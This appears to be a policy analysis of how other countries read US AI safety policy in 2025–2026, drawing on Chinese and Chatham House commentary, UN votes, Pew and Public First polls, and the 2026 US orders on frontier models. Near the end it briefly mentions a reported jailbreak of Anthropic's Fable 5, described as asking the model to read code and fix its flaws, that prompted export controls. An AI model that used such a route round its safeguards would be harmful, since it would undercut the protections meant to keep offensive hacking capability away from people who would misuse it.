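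China's domestic policy supports this reading better than the Shanghai plan, which was addressed to foreigners. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines to the officials who would carry out "AI Plus", its programme for spreading AI through the economy. The guidelines set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030. A short passage on safety near the end mentions opaque models, invented answers and algorithmic discrimination, but not weapons or loss of control. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese regulators had other rules for AI, so the guidelines are not a complete record of their concerns.

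WIRED's comparison is therefore sound on diplomacy, since China had become more willing than the United States to discuss AI governance with everybody. But it is misleading on precautions against catastrophe, because the American government still had the larger testing programme and, in July 2025, had explained the purpose of its tests in more detail than China had.

### Xiao Qian and Chatham House

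Xiao Qian, a scholar at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, published the fullest Chinese assessment of the American plan on 10 September. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) wrote that Trump's administration, like Biden's, saw AI as essential to national security and economic competitiveness and wanted to keep America in the lead, but that the two differed over how to do it.

Xiao described a "fundamental ideological shift" towards "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to develop a technology without first getting approval. Under this approach, Xiao explained, technological progress came before precaution. As evidence, Xiao mainly cited the threat to withhold federal funds from states with strict AI laws, the easing of environmental rules for data centres, and the $500 billion that companies had pledged to Stargate, a private infrastructure project that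 Trump promoted. Xiao attributed the approach to the "tech right", conservative entrepreneurs and investors from Silicon Valley who favoured free markets and opposed "woke" culture. Some of them now held office, including David Sacks, an investor and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had a central part in drafting both the plan and the executive orders that accompanied it.

This is closer to a judgement about safety than anything Chinese officials had said in February. A government that minimises precaution as a matter of ideology would be unlikely to give up much to prevent a catastrophe, but Xiao does not draw that conclusion or discuss catastrophic risk. The essay's examples of rules that Trump had removed concern diversity requirements and environmental limits on data centres, and omit Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers. Xiao also does not mention the model evaluations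 or the biosecurity measures, which would have complicated the argument.

Xiao's account of continuity fits the low expectations that Chinese observers already had under Biden. The new factor was the influence of people who thought precaution itself was a mistake. An observer could reasonably fear that they would be harder to persuade than Biden's officials, even if an incident frightened them.

The London foreign-policy institute Chatham House focused more on what the plan meant for America's allies. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners*, published on 29 July 2025, argued that Washington saw the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China would supply. The White House wanted consortia of American companies to export complete packages of chips, models, software and standards. Chatham House compared the likely result to the dominance of Microsoft Office,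 with customers dependent on one supplier for everything.

Its figures show why a British analyst might worry about this. About three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance was in the United States, while the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects would together provide perhaps 2 per cent of global computing supply in 2027. Chatham House was pleasantly surprised by the support for open models, which a country like Britain could build on without offending its closest ally. It did not mention IST's fear that Washington was ignoring the most dangerous future systems.

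Chatham House observed that the plan left room to cooperate on export controls but "stops short of calling for global collaboration on AI safety or security". The biosecurity passage is an exception, because the White House wrote there that it would be essential to work with allies and partners so that other countries adopted DNA screening too. This request is narrow and asks others to adopt an American measure, which rather supports Chatham House's general point. Still, it concerns one of the gravest dangers on the list and was an obvious place to start for a European government that wanted to work with Washington.

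The chip controls, which Chinese writers had long cited as proof of American hostility, became harder to interpret that summer. The White House proposed to strengthen them and to explore using features of the chips to verify their location. But the administration also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to the Just Security article on duelling strategies, China discouraged its companies from buying the H20, alleging that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The H20 decision suggested that Washington, which had seemed willing to lose sales to stay ahead, sometimes put sales first.

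### The vote in New York

The American plan's section "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" named the UN, the G7, the G20 and several others, and said that too many of their efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. The Chinese plan called the UN the main channel for governing AI and supported two bodies that the UN was about to create: a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual discussion among governments.

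The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), followed from the Global Digital Compact, which member states had adopted the previous September, while Biden was president. The American delegation could have forced a vote. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But it may have let the AI resolution pass without supporting it, because it judged that the fight was not worth having.

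In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system for verification, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. The next day Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. The two statements are compatible, because the administration could want other countries' help against biological weapons while denying the UN any authority over AI.

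On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The UN's official summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the panel's Russian member. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

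The American representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to return to its core missions, such as international peace and security, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". AP (2026), which named her as Lauren Lovelace, reported that she also criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She promised support for "like-minded nations" working together on AI according to shared values, repeating almost word for word a sentence of the July plan, whose section on countering Chinese influence had made the vote predictable.

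The panel's job was to publish an annual report drawing together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it had no power to regulate. Two of its forty members were Chinese and two were American, so it was not a Chinese body either. The objection therefore had to be to the UN's involvement itself, or to how it might develop.

The American representative placed AI under economic and strategic competition. A government preoccupied with catastrophic risk might have placed it under peace and security, the mission the administration was telling the UN to concentrate on. This is a reason to lower an estimate of US concern, but only a modest one, because a government that took catastrophe very seriously might still prefer to deal with it through its own agencies and a few trusted allies, and might doubt that a panel of forty people chosen by the UN would help.

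### How other countries responded

AP reported that America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere had voted for the panel, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. Some allies outside the EU, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea, also joined an EU statement, read out by Cyprus, that welcomed the panel and asked its members to uphold their scientific independence.

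Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris statement, but this time it spoke separately and did not follow the Americans. Its representative said the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and rigour. The representative asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The Americans had also complained about transparency, but Britain treated it as a problem the panel could fix.

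Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes India and nearly every African state. Its representative regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter" and repeated the group's demand for international rules that would give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI. She also talked about public services, education and health. Mexico regretted the vote too. In the official summary, the developing countries mainly complain that Washington broke a consensus that mattered to them, and no speaker accuses the Americans of neglecting the dangers of AI.

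Even this bloc was not united, since Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to it. The summary records no separate speech by India or Japan. Japan is also not listed among the countries that joined the EU statement, although it had signed in Paris and belonged to the international network of institutes. Japan may have had many reasons to stay quiet, including its dependence on the US for security, and its silence doesn't show what its officials thought about American concern over catastrophe.

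China's representative asked the panel to make capacity building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran made a similar point. China could have used the occasion to ask the panel to concentrate on the gravest risks, so its contribution weakens the idea that it had taken over as the champion of safety.

Governments with very different views of AI could also oppose the same UN text. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved another draft on AI governance, proposed by Russia, by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the draft concerned the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development, and that both the United States and the European Union objected. Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную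 Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report for Russian state media, quotes a Russian diplomat who credited the result to states that wanted a digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations. The EU's objection does not show that it had stopped worrying about AI, and the American vote in February should be read with the same caution.

### The New Delhi declaration

Four days after the vote in New York, India opened the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and the first in a developing country. The hosts named it the AI Impact Summit, continuing the drift in the titles from "safety" to "action" to "impact". At the end, the United States joined the summit's declaration, along with Britain, China and more than eighty other countries and organisations. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier.

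The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI: access to computing power and data, skills, scientific research, and applications for development. It supports secure and trustworthy AI in general terms, relies on voluntary measures, and places no duty on frontier developers. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. His government then endorsed the declaration, which was consistent with that position because the text did not amount to global governance.

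Within ten days, the United States opposed a body with a standing role in the UN, even a purely advisory one, in New York and signed a voluntary statement hosted by a friendly government in New Delhi. Neither decision had much to do with catastrophic risk, so the signature gave observers as little reason to change their estimate of US concern as the refusal to sign in Paris had.

The American endorsement was valuable to India because it let the hosts present a text that both superpowers supported, on the subjects that mattered most to India and other developing countries. African governments and the rest of the Group of 77 had asked in New York for a fair share of the technology, and the New Delhi summit addressed that request directly. These governments could sign without settling whether Washington feared a catastrophe.

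## What surveys of the public abroad show

The governments that signed in New Delhi or kept quiet in New York had to consider their relations with Washington. People answering a pollster have much less reason to be tactful, so polls might in principle show more candidly what foreigners thought of American AI policy. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, came close to this in early 2025, when it asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively. That question is much broader than whether Washington would make sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe.

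### Pew's survey of 2025

For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. It interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries, most of them European, and face to face in ten others, and used a panel in Australia. It also surveyed 3,605 adults in the United States in late March. Pew did not poll people in China.

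The interviews began twelve days before Trump took office, so some respondents may have answered while Biden was still president. They ended before the Commerce Department renamed the American testing institute and before the White House published its action plan. The answers can reflect, at most, the revocation of the order, the Paris summit and whatever else people had heard about Trump that winter.

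In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), interviewers asked how much people trusted the EU, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The possible answers were a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure. The median share across countries with at least some trust was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 48% distrusted the United States and 60% distrusted China.

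The medians hide enormous differences between countries. The first three columns below give the percentage with a lot of trust or some trust, and the last gives the percentage who had heard or read nothing at all about AI:

| Country | Trust the US | Trust China | Trust the EU | Heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79 | 79 | 72 | 32 |
| Israel | 70 | 22 | 54 | 18 |
| India | 64 | 27 | 44 | 35 |
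| Kenya | 62 | 61 | 58 | 49 |
| South Korea | 58 | 21 | 53 | 21 |
| Hungary | 56 | 43 | 56 | 8 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 64 | 58 | 43 |
| South Africa | 50 | 57 | 42 | 34 |
| Japan | 41 | 7 | 43 | 11 |
| Greece | 37 | 34 | 38 | 17 |
| Poland | 37 | 13 | 44 | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 37 | 24 | 56 | 10 |
| Netherlands | 35 | 25 | 68 | 10 |
| Argentina | 35 | 39 | 31 | 28 |
| Brazil | 35 | 32 | 26 | 30 |
| Spain | 34 | 31 | 61 | 14 |
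| Canada | 33 | 17 | 57 | 8 |
| Germany | 33 | 23 | 71 | 4 |
| Italy | 32 | 33 | 42 | 9 |
| Australia | 30 | 15 | 59 | 3 |
| Sweden | 25 | 15 | 54 | 8 |
| Mexico | 24 | 38 | 35 | 27 |
| Turkey | 23 | 32 | 36 | 25 |
| France | 21 | 17 | 47 | 8 |

In all ten European countries except Hungary, more people distrusted the United States than trusted it. The EU's lead was widest in western Europe, Canada and Australia. In eight of the 24 countries, including India, Israel and Brazil, people trusted the United States more than the EU.

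Trust in China exceeded trust in the United States by 14 points in Mexico, 10 in Indonesia, 9 in Turkey, 7 in South Africa and 4 in Argentina. Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average, so the gap in Argentina could be due to chance, and the two powers were effectively tied in Italy, Kenya and Nigeria. In Indonesia and South Africa, at least half of adults trusted both powers, while in Mexico and Turkey a majority distrusted the United States and only about a third trusted China.

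### Politics and general liking

In 15 countries, people on the political right trusted the United States more than people on the left did. In Spain, 45% of those on the right trusted it, compared with 21% of those on the left, and in Australia the figures were 53% and 15%. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe, such as Reform UK, Vox in Spain and the Alternative for Germany, also generally trusted the United States more than other voters did. Among Americans, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their own country.

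Left-wing and right-wing Spaniards had access to the same news about the revoked order and Vance's speech. Many probably answered according to what they thought of Trump, but people may also have disagreed about what effective regulation is. Vance had argued in Paris that heavy rules would kill the industry, and a Spaniard who agreed could trust the United States to regulate AI well because he expected it to regulate very little. Pew would have counted him as trusting the United States even if he thought Washington had no fear of a catastrophe.

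Attitudes to the United States as a whole made an even larger difference. Among Turks with a favourable view of the country, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Pew Research Center found a gap in the same direction in every surveyed country outside the United States, and the same pattern for China in all 25 countries. It seems far more likely that people answered a question about an unfamiliar subject based on how they already felt about the United States than that a reckless AI policy turned some of them against it.

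In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard or read nothing about AI, yet only 19% were unsure whether to trust the United States to regulate it. Even if everyone who was unsure had heard nothing about AI, nearly 30% of adults must have given an opinion on the regulation of a technology they had never heard of, and their answers cannot reflect any judgement of Executive Order 14179.

People worried about AI trusted the United States less. In Brazil, 30% of those mainly concerned about AI's growing use in daily life trusted the United States, compared with 58% of those mainly excited. But worried people also tended to have less trust in China, the EU and their own governments, so this gap is little evidence of distrust of Washington in particular. Differences by party are also little evidence of it. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most countries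 supporters of the governing party had more faith in their own country's ability to regulate AI.

### What respondents had in mind

Before asking about AI, Pew's interviewers described it as a technology that learns tasks people typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Someone relying on that description might think of surveillance cameras or call centres without staff, but would be unlikely to think of engineered viruses or a system escaping its makers' control.

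Polls on AI mostly ask about ordinary effects such as job loss. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 37-country study whose main findings concern jobs, inequality and daily life. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that 52% of people worldwide said in 2025 that AI products and services made them nervous. That share had risen even as more people said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. We can't infer people's views on catastrophic risk from their nervousness about AI products.

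Trust also combines several judgements. Someone could believe that American officials were terrified of AI but tell Pew that he did not trust the United States, because he thought those officials incompetent or too close to the companies to act. Someone else could think Washington indifferent to catastrophe but very good at policing fraud. To separate such views, a pollster would have to ask directly whether the American government would accept lost sales, or a slower pace, to reduce the chance of a disaster.

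### No reading from before 2025

Whitford (2025), in *EU leads in trust as regulator amid global AI concern, Pew says*, called the Pew report the first of its kind. When Pew reported on trust in regulation again in 2026, it compared the results only with those of 2025. Without a 2024 figure to compare with the 37%, the surveys cannot show whether the revocation or the Paris summit changed foreign opinion, or whether the distrust of the United States reported in October 2025 headlines was new.

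Americans answered a similar question before and after the change of government. In August 2024, 29% had at least some confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 25% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share with no confidence at all rose from 21% to 26%. The decline in confidence is small, possibly because gains among Republicans offset some of the losses among Democrats.

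The American results also depend heavily on wording. In March 2025, 44% of Americans said they trusted "the United States" to regulate AI effectively, far above either figure for "the U.S. government". The answer scales differed too, so the two questions don't measure the same thing. Foreign respondents were asked only about "the United States", and some may have been thinking of American courts, scientists or companies.

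### The repeat in twelve other countries

Pew asked the question again in 2026, surveying 13,696 adults between 8 February and 13 May in 12 countries that were not in the 2025 survey. This time China came first, with a median of 43% trusting it to regulate AI, followed by the United States with 35% and the EU with 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026).

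China was trusted more than the United States or the EU in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem (which Pew counts as one country). Singaporeans trusted China and the EU most. Trust in the United States and China was about equal in Ghana, Peru and Colombia, and trust in all three was about equal in Chile and Thailand. The United States was the most trusted only in the Philippines.

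Trust in China was 27% in the 2025 report and 43% in the 2026 report, but most of that difference probably comes from the choice of countries. Nearly all the countries in the 2026 survey are middle-income. In the nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey), the median for China was already 39%.

The same calculation gives a 2025 median of 50% for the United States in the nine countries, well above the 35% of 2026. No country is in both sets, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from falling trust and how much from the choice of countries. The 2026 set includes places where the United States was already unpopular or has become so, such as Pakistan, where only 36% of people call it a reliable partner and 84% say so of China.

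Pew could have settled this when it returned to all 24 foreign countries in 2026. It asked people there again how much they had heard about AI (Pew Research Center, *Who has heard or read a lot about AI*, 2026), but it asked about trust in regulation only in the 12 countries new to the survey. As of its September 2026 report, Pew had not asked the trust question twice in any country.

Awareness was also very low in some countries in the new set, such as Bangladesh, where 4% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI. Within many countries, better-informed people were more trusting. In Sri Lanka, 76% of adults who had heard a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who had heard less. Pew Research Center explains that less informed people are often more likely to say they are unsure.

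### The general fall in American standing

Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, thought China's lead in trust on AI in the 12 countries was probably due in part to favourable views of China, according to IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*, a Portuguese news report. She said these views tend to be common in middle-income countries and have improved in many places since 2025. She did not mention American AI policy.

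Pew Research Center's main international survey of 2026 covered 42,151 adults in 36 countries over the same months. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* reports that China had the better image in most of those countries. The United States was ahead in only six, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. In 2025, views of the United States had already worsened, but most people still preferred it to China.

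In 2023, 57% of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States and 14% had one of China. The two were equal by 2025, and in 2026 the figures were 33% for the United States and 44% for China. In Sweden, the share who thought the American government respected its people's personal freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%. Even so, across the 36 countries, more people said the American government respected such freedoms than said the Chinese government did. The survey ended the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, so the answers don't reflect that meeting.

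Few Canadians can have turned against the United States because Trump revoked an order on AI reporting. But if trust in the country on AI follows general opinion of it, that trust probably fell in Canada too, and would have fallen even if Trump had kept Biden's policy. A future Pew survey that found lower trust across the same 24 countries would therefore not show by itself that foreigners had noticed a retreat from AI safety. Policy would be a plausible cause if trust on AI had dropped much further than favourability, especially among people who knew the subject.

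### Who people thought was ahead

Public First, a London research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a June 2026 report. The firm is not connected with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs (GZERO Media, 2026). The countries were Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam, so this poll left out China as well.

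In 11 of the 15 countries surveyed, more respondents put China ahead on AI capability and innovation than put the United States ahead. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a clear majority in each of the 11, which seems too strong. China led without a majority in four of them, according to a Russian-language article that appears to translate a report on the American site Futurism. The figures were 44% for China and 26% for the United States in Britain, 40% to 27% in both Canada and France, and 49% to 36% in Mexico.

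The American result is a reason for caution about the other countries' figures. Public First found that 51% of Americans thought their country was ahead and 24% thought China was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 Americans from 22 to 28 June, reports that only 12% said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% said China was, 18% called them equal and 33% were unsure. Public First's published shares leave no room for an "equal" answer, but that option cannot explain the reversal, because China would still have led by 36% to 30% if everyone who chose it in Pew's survey had picked the United States. Differences in question wording or in how the pollsters found respondents must account for much of the gap, and they could have affected the Canadian or French figures too.

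Public First also found that respondents trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models and then, just behind, American ones. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Among non-Americans, 19% said they did not trust an American model. Together with the capability result, this suggests that many people rated Chinese AI highly without preferring to use it. The Next Web relates this to worries about data, since more than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country.

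Trust in a model as a product can differ from trust in the government of the country where it was made. Someone may rely on ChatGPT because it works well and have no opinion on whether the White House would delay a dangerous new version. Most of the people who told Public First that they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

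## The 2026 orders on frontier models and how they were read abroad

American policy on the most capable models began to change while Pew was still interviewing people for its 2026 survey. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected companies and agencies so that they could fix their own systems first. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

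Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, wrote that the model had "spooked the national security apparatus" in Washington. She gave two other reasons for the White House's change of mind. Other countries had begun to write their own rules, and David Sacks, who had argued for innovation above almost everything else, had lost his post in March. By May officials were considering "a formal government review process" for new models before release.

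### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May, but called it off hours before the ceremony. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes his explanation that the United States was leading China and he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". The order he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft.

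In the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they planned to share it with "other trusted partners", and could work with officials on choosing those partners. Trump added that the section should not be read as requiring a licence or approval.

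The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, although many summaries, including Sheehan's and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), describe them as running up to general release. For Mythos, partners got the model long before the public did. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* called American officials' earlier access a "preview before the preview". Foreign governments had reason to care, because these officials would see a model before any British tester or European bank and would then help decide whether the tester or the bank saw it at all.

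The order dealt only with hacking and left out the tests for weapons risks that Trump's own action plan had recommended the year before. It went beyond testing, though, with measures that suggest the government expected cyberattacks. Trump ordered a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and he wanted defensive tools to reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

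*A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026), from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, called the order "a small but meaningful shift" that was far from a U-turn. It attributed the shift to Mythos and the midterm elections. Nearly twice as many American voters viewed AI negatively as positively, and Steve Bannon, a prominent voice on the populist right, had urged Trump to vet AI models. The order was signed five months before the election, which makes it weaker evidence that officials feared AI, since a president who thought the danger exaggerated might still have signed it for electoral reasons.

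The think tank also doubted that the agencies could do the work. The federal agency that defends civilian networks had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200 under Trump, and CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. The administration reportedly planned to hire about 800 cybersecurity specialists through another programme, too few to make up the loss. The cuts are hard to reconcile with a strong fear of cyberattack, though most of them probably came before anyone in the White House had heard of Mythos.

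Sheehan questioned whether Trump had needed to choose between testing and staying ahead. He wrote that China largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations. Rules from 2023 require Chinese developers to register models with the government and test them before public release with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics. The model must answer at least 90% "correctly". Some companies waited months for a decision, and others gave up on generative AI. But the leading companies soon produced models that competed with American ones, because talent, capital and computing power mattered more than the rules.

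This is a good answer to the claim that any pre-release testing loses the race, but it doesn't show that testing has no drawbacks. Sheehan himself says the rules slowed deployment at first, and nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have got without them. Most of the Chinese tests also check for politically forbidden content, so they aren't evidence that Beijing was more worried than Washington about hacking or biological weapons.

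The May cancellation suggests that an outsider's estimate of US concern should be low. Trump treated a voluntary 90-day review as a threat to the American lead and a shorter one as acceptable. Even if he was wrong about the threat, a small perceived risk to that lead was enough to make him hesitate.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed an instruction to the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replacing one Biden had issued in October 2024. Trump wanted these agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. He also wanted contracts to ensure that no company could disable a system the military depended on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies were to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violated the policy,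 with waivers of up to a year where national security required them.

The background was a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company had refused contract terms that allowed "any lawful use" of its models, and insisted on keeping its bans on using them for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before, and a federal court blocked the label.

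In the memorandum, Trump required that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and told agencies to prioritize research on those qualities. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which researchers who fear losing control of AI also want. But the memorandum gives that ability to commanders, and a developer who discovered a dangerous fault in a model already in military use would need the government's agreement before altering it.

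In another passage, which may have interested regulators in Brussels, Trump told the intelligence agencies to give priority to analysing foreign AI technology, along with foreign "AI governance and policies" that threatened American security or competitiveness. Lutnick had given CAISI a related task the year before, telling it to resist burdensome foreign regulation.

### Fudan's reading

The most detailed Chinese analysis came on 24 June from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which Shanghai had announced at its conference in July 2025 and which Fudan University hosts. The university's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) argues that the United States was "not simply shifting from deregulation to regulation". According to the paper, Washington still wanted light rules for the industry, but where national security was at stake, it now sought to see new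 capabilities earlier, coordinate their development and control who got them.

They describe a three-step progression. In January 2025 Trump dismantled Biden's constraints. Later that year he began to steer computing power, data and research towards national goals through the action plan and the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy. In 2026 the security agencies began intervening directly in the release of models, the choice of suppliers and the limits suppliers could set on use.

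On this account, the revocation of Biden's order and the June 2026 order are parts of one policy, under which the state grew more involved throughout while rules for ordinary commerce stayed light. This explains the evidence better than Nguyen's claim that Trump had "pulled a 180". Trump objected to "overly burdensome regulation" in the first section of the June order, and the memorandum's duties fall on agencies and their contractors.

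The researchers' harshest judgement applies only to the memorandum's "red-line mechanism", which they call "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment". Trump had written that the national security agencies must not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and that commanders would be accountable for this. The researchers object that he did not say whether Congress, the courts or the president has the authority to draw such lines. They rely on Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thought everything would depend on implementation and noted the White House's record of treating executive power as unconstrained.

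The point is sound and matches the reasoning about costly signals, because announcing a limit does not commit someone who can reinterpret it alone. But the researchers do not extend this judgement to the rest of the policy. They treat the contract clauses, early access and selection of partners as instruments with real effects.

They also accept that Washington had a genuine security worry, which Chinese commentators in February 2025 had hardly discussed. In their view, the Mythos episode taught American officials that frontier AI was both a national asset and a vulnerability, and this led to the June order. They also note that American agencies disagreed. The Commerce Department worried about capabilities leaking abroad, while the NSA valued the same capabilities for its own operations and reportedly kept using Mythos Preview throughout the dispute.

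They were less positive about the consequences for the rest of the world. They expected access to the best models to depend on a country's security profile and its place in an American circle of trust, which would likely leave out developing countries and open-source developers. Like the Chinese plan of 2025, they recommended more inclusive multilateral governance. They also worried that faster military use of AI could turn a local clash into a larger one, since governments have no mature channels for warning each other about AI incidents. They wrote that the memorandum's classified annex would make it hard for outsiders to judge how American rules on autonomous weapons were changing.

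The researchers cite mostly American documents, newspapers and think tanks. Their analysis shows how a semi-official Chinese centre wanted to present the change, but adds little about what Chinese officials privately knew.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards for general use. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to the company to impose export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The firm described the extension of export controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, as unprecedented.

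Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

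Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and outsiders could not check its account. Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the trade-control term for goods reaching the wrong users. In July S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

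### Europe's complaint

In February 2025 many Europeans criticised Washington for neglecting the dangers of AI. In June 2026 Washington restricted a model it considered dangerous, and Europeans criticised that too, mainly because they lost access without warning. That objection is consistent with their earlier criticism.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns", but called them a challenge shared by every jurisdiction and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The EU had particular reason to be annoyed,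 because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and it lost that access within days.

Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The far-right leaders Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for European "sovereignty" in AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the episode as a step towards treating such cut-offs as normal.

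Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment" of joint European investment in models, chips and computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that Europe could not build a rival to Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data centres and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping, in Tübingen, notes that Germany's power generation has fallen to its 1985 level.

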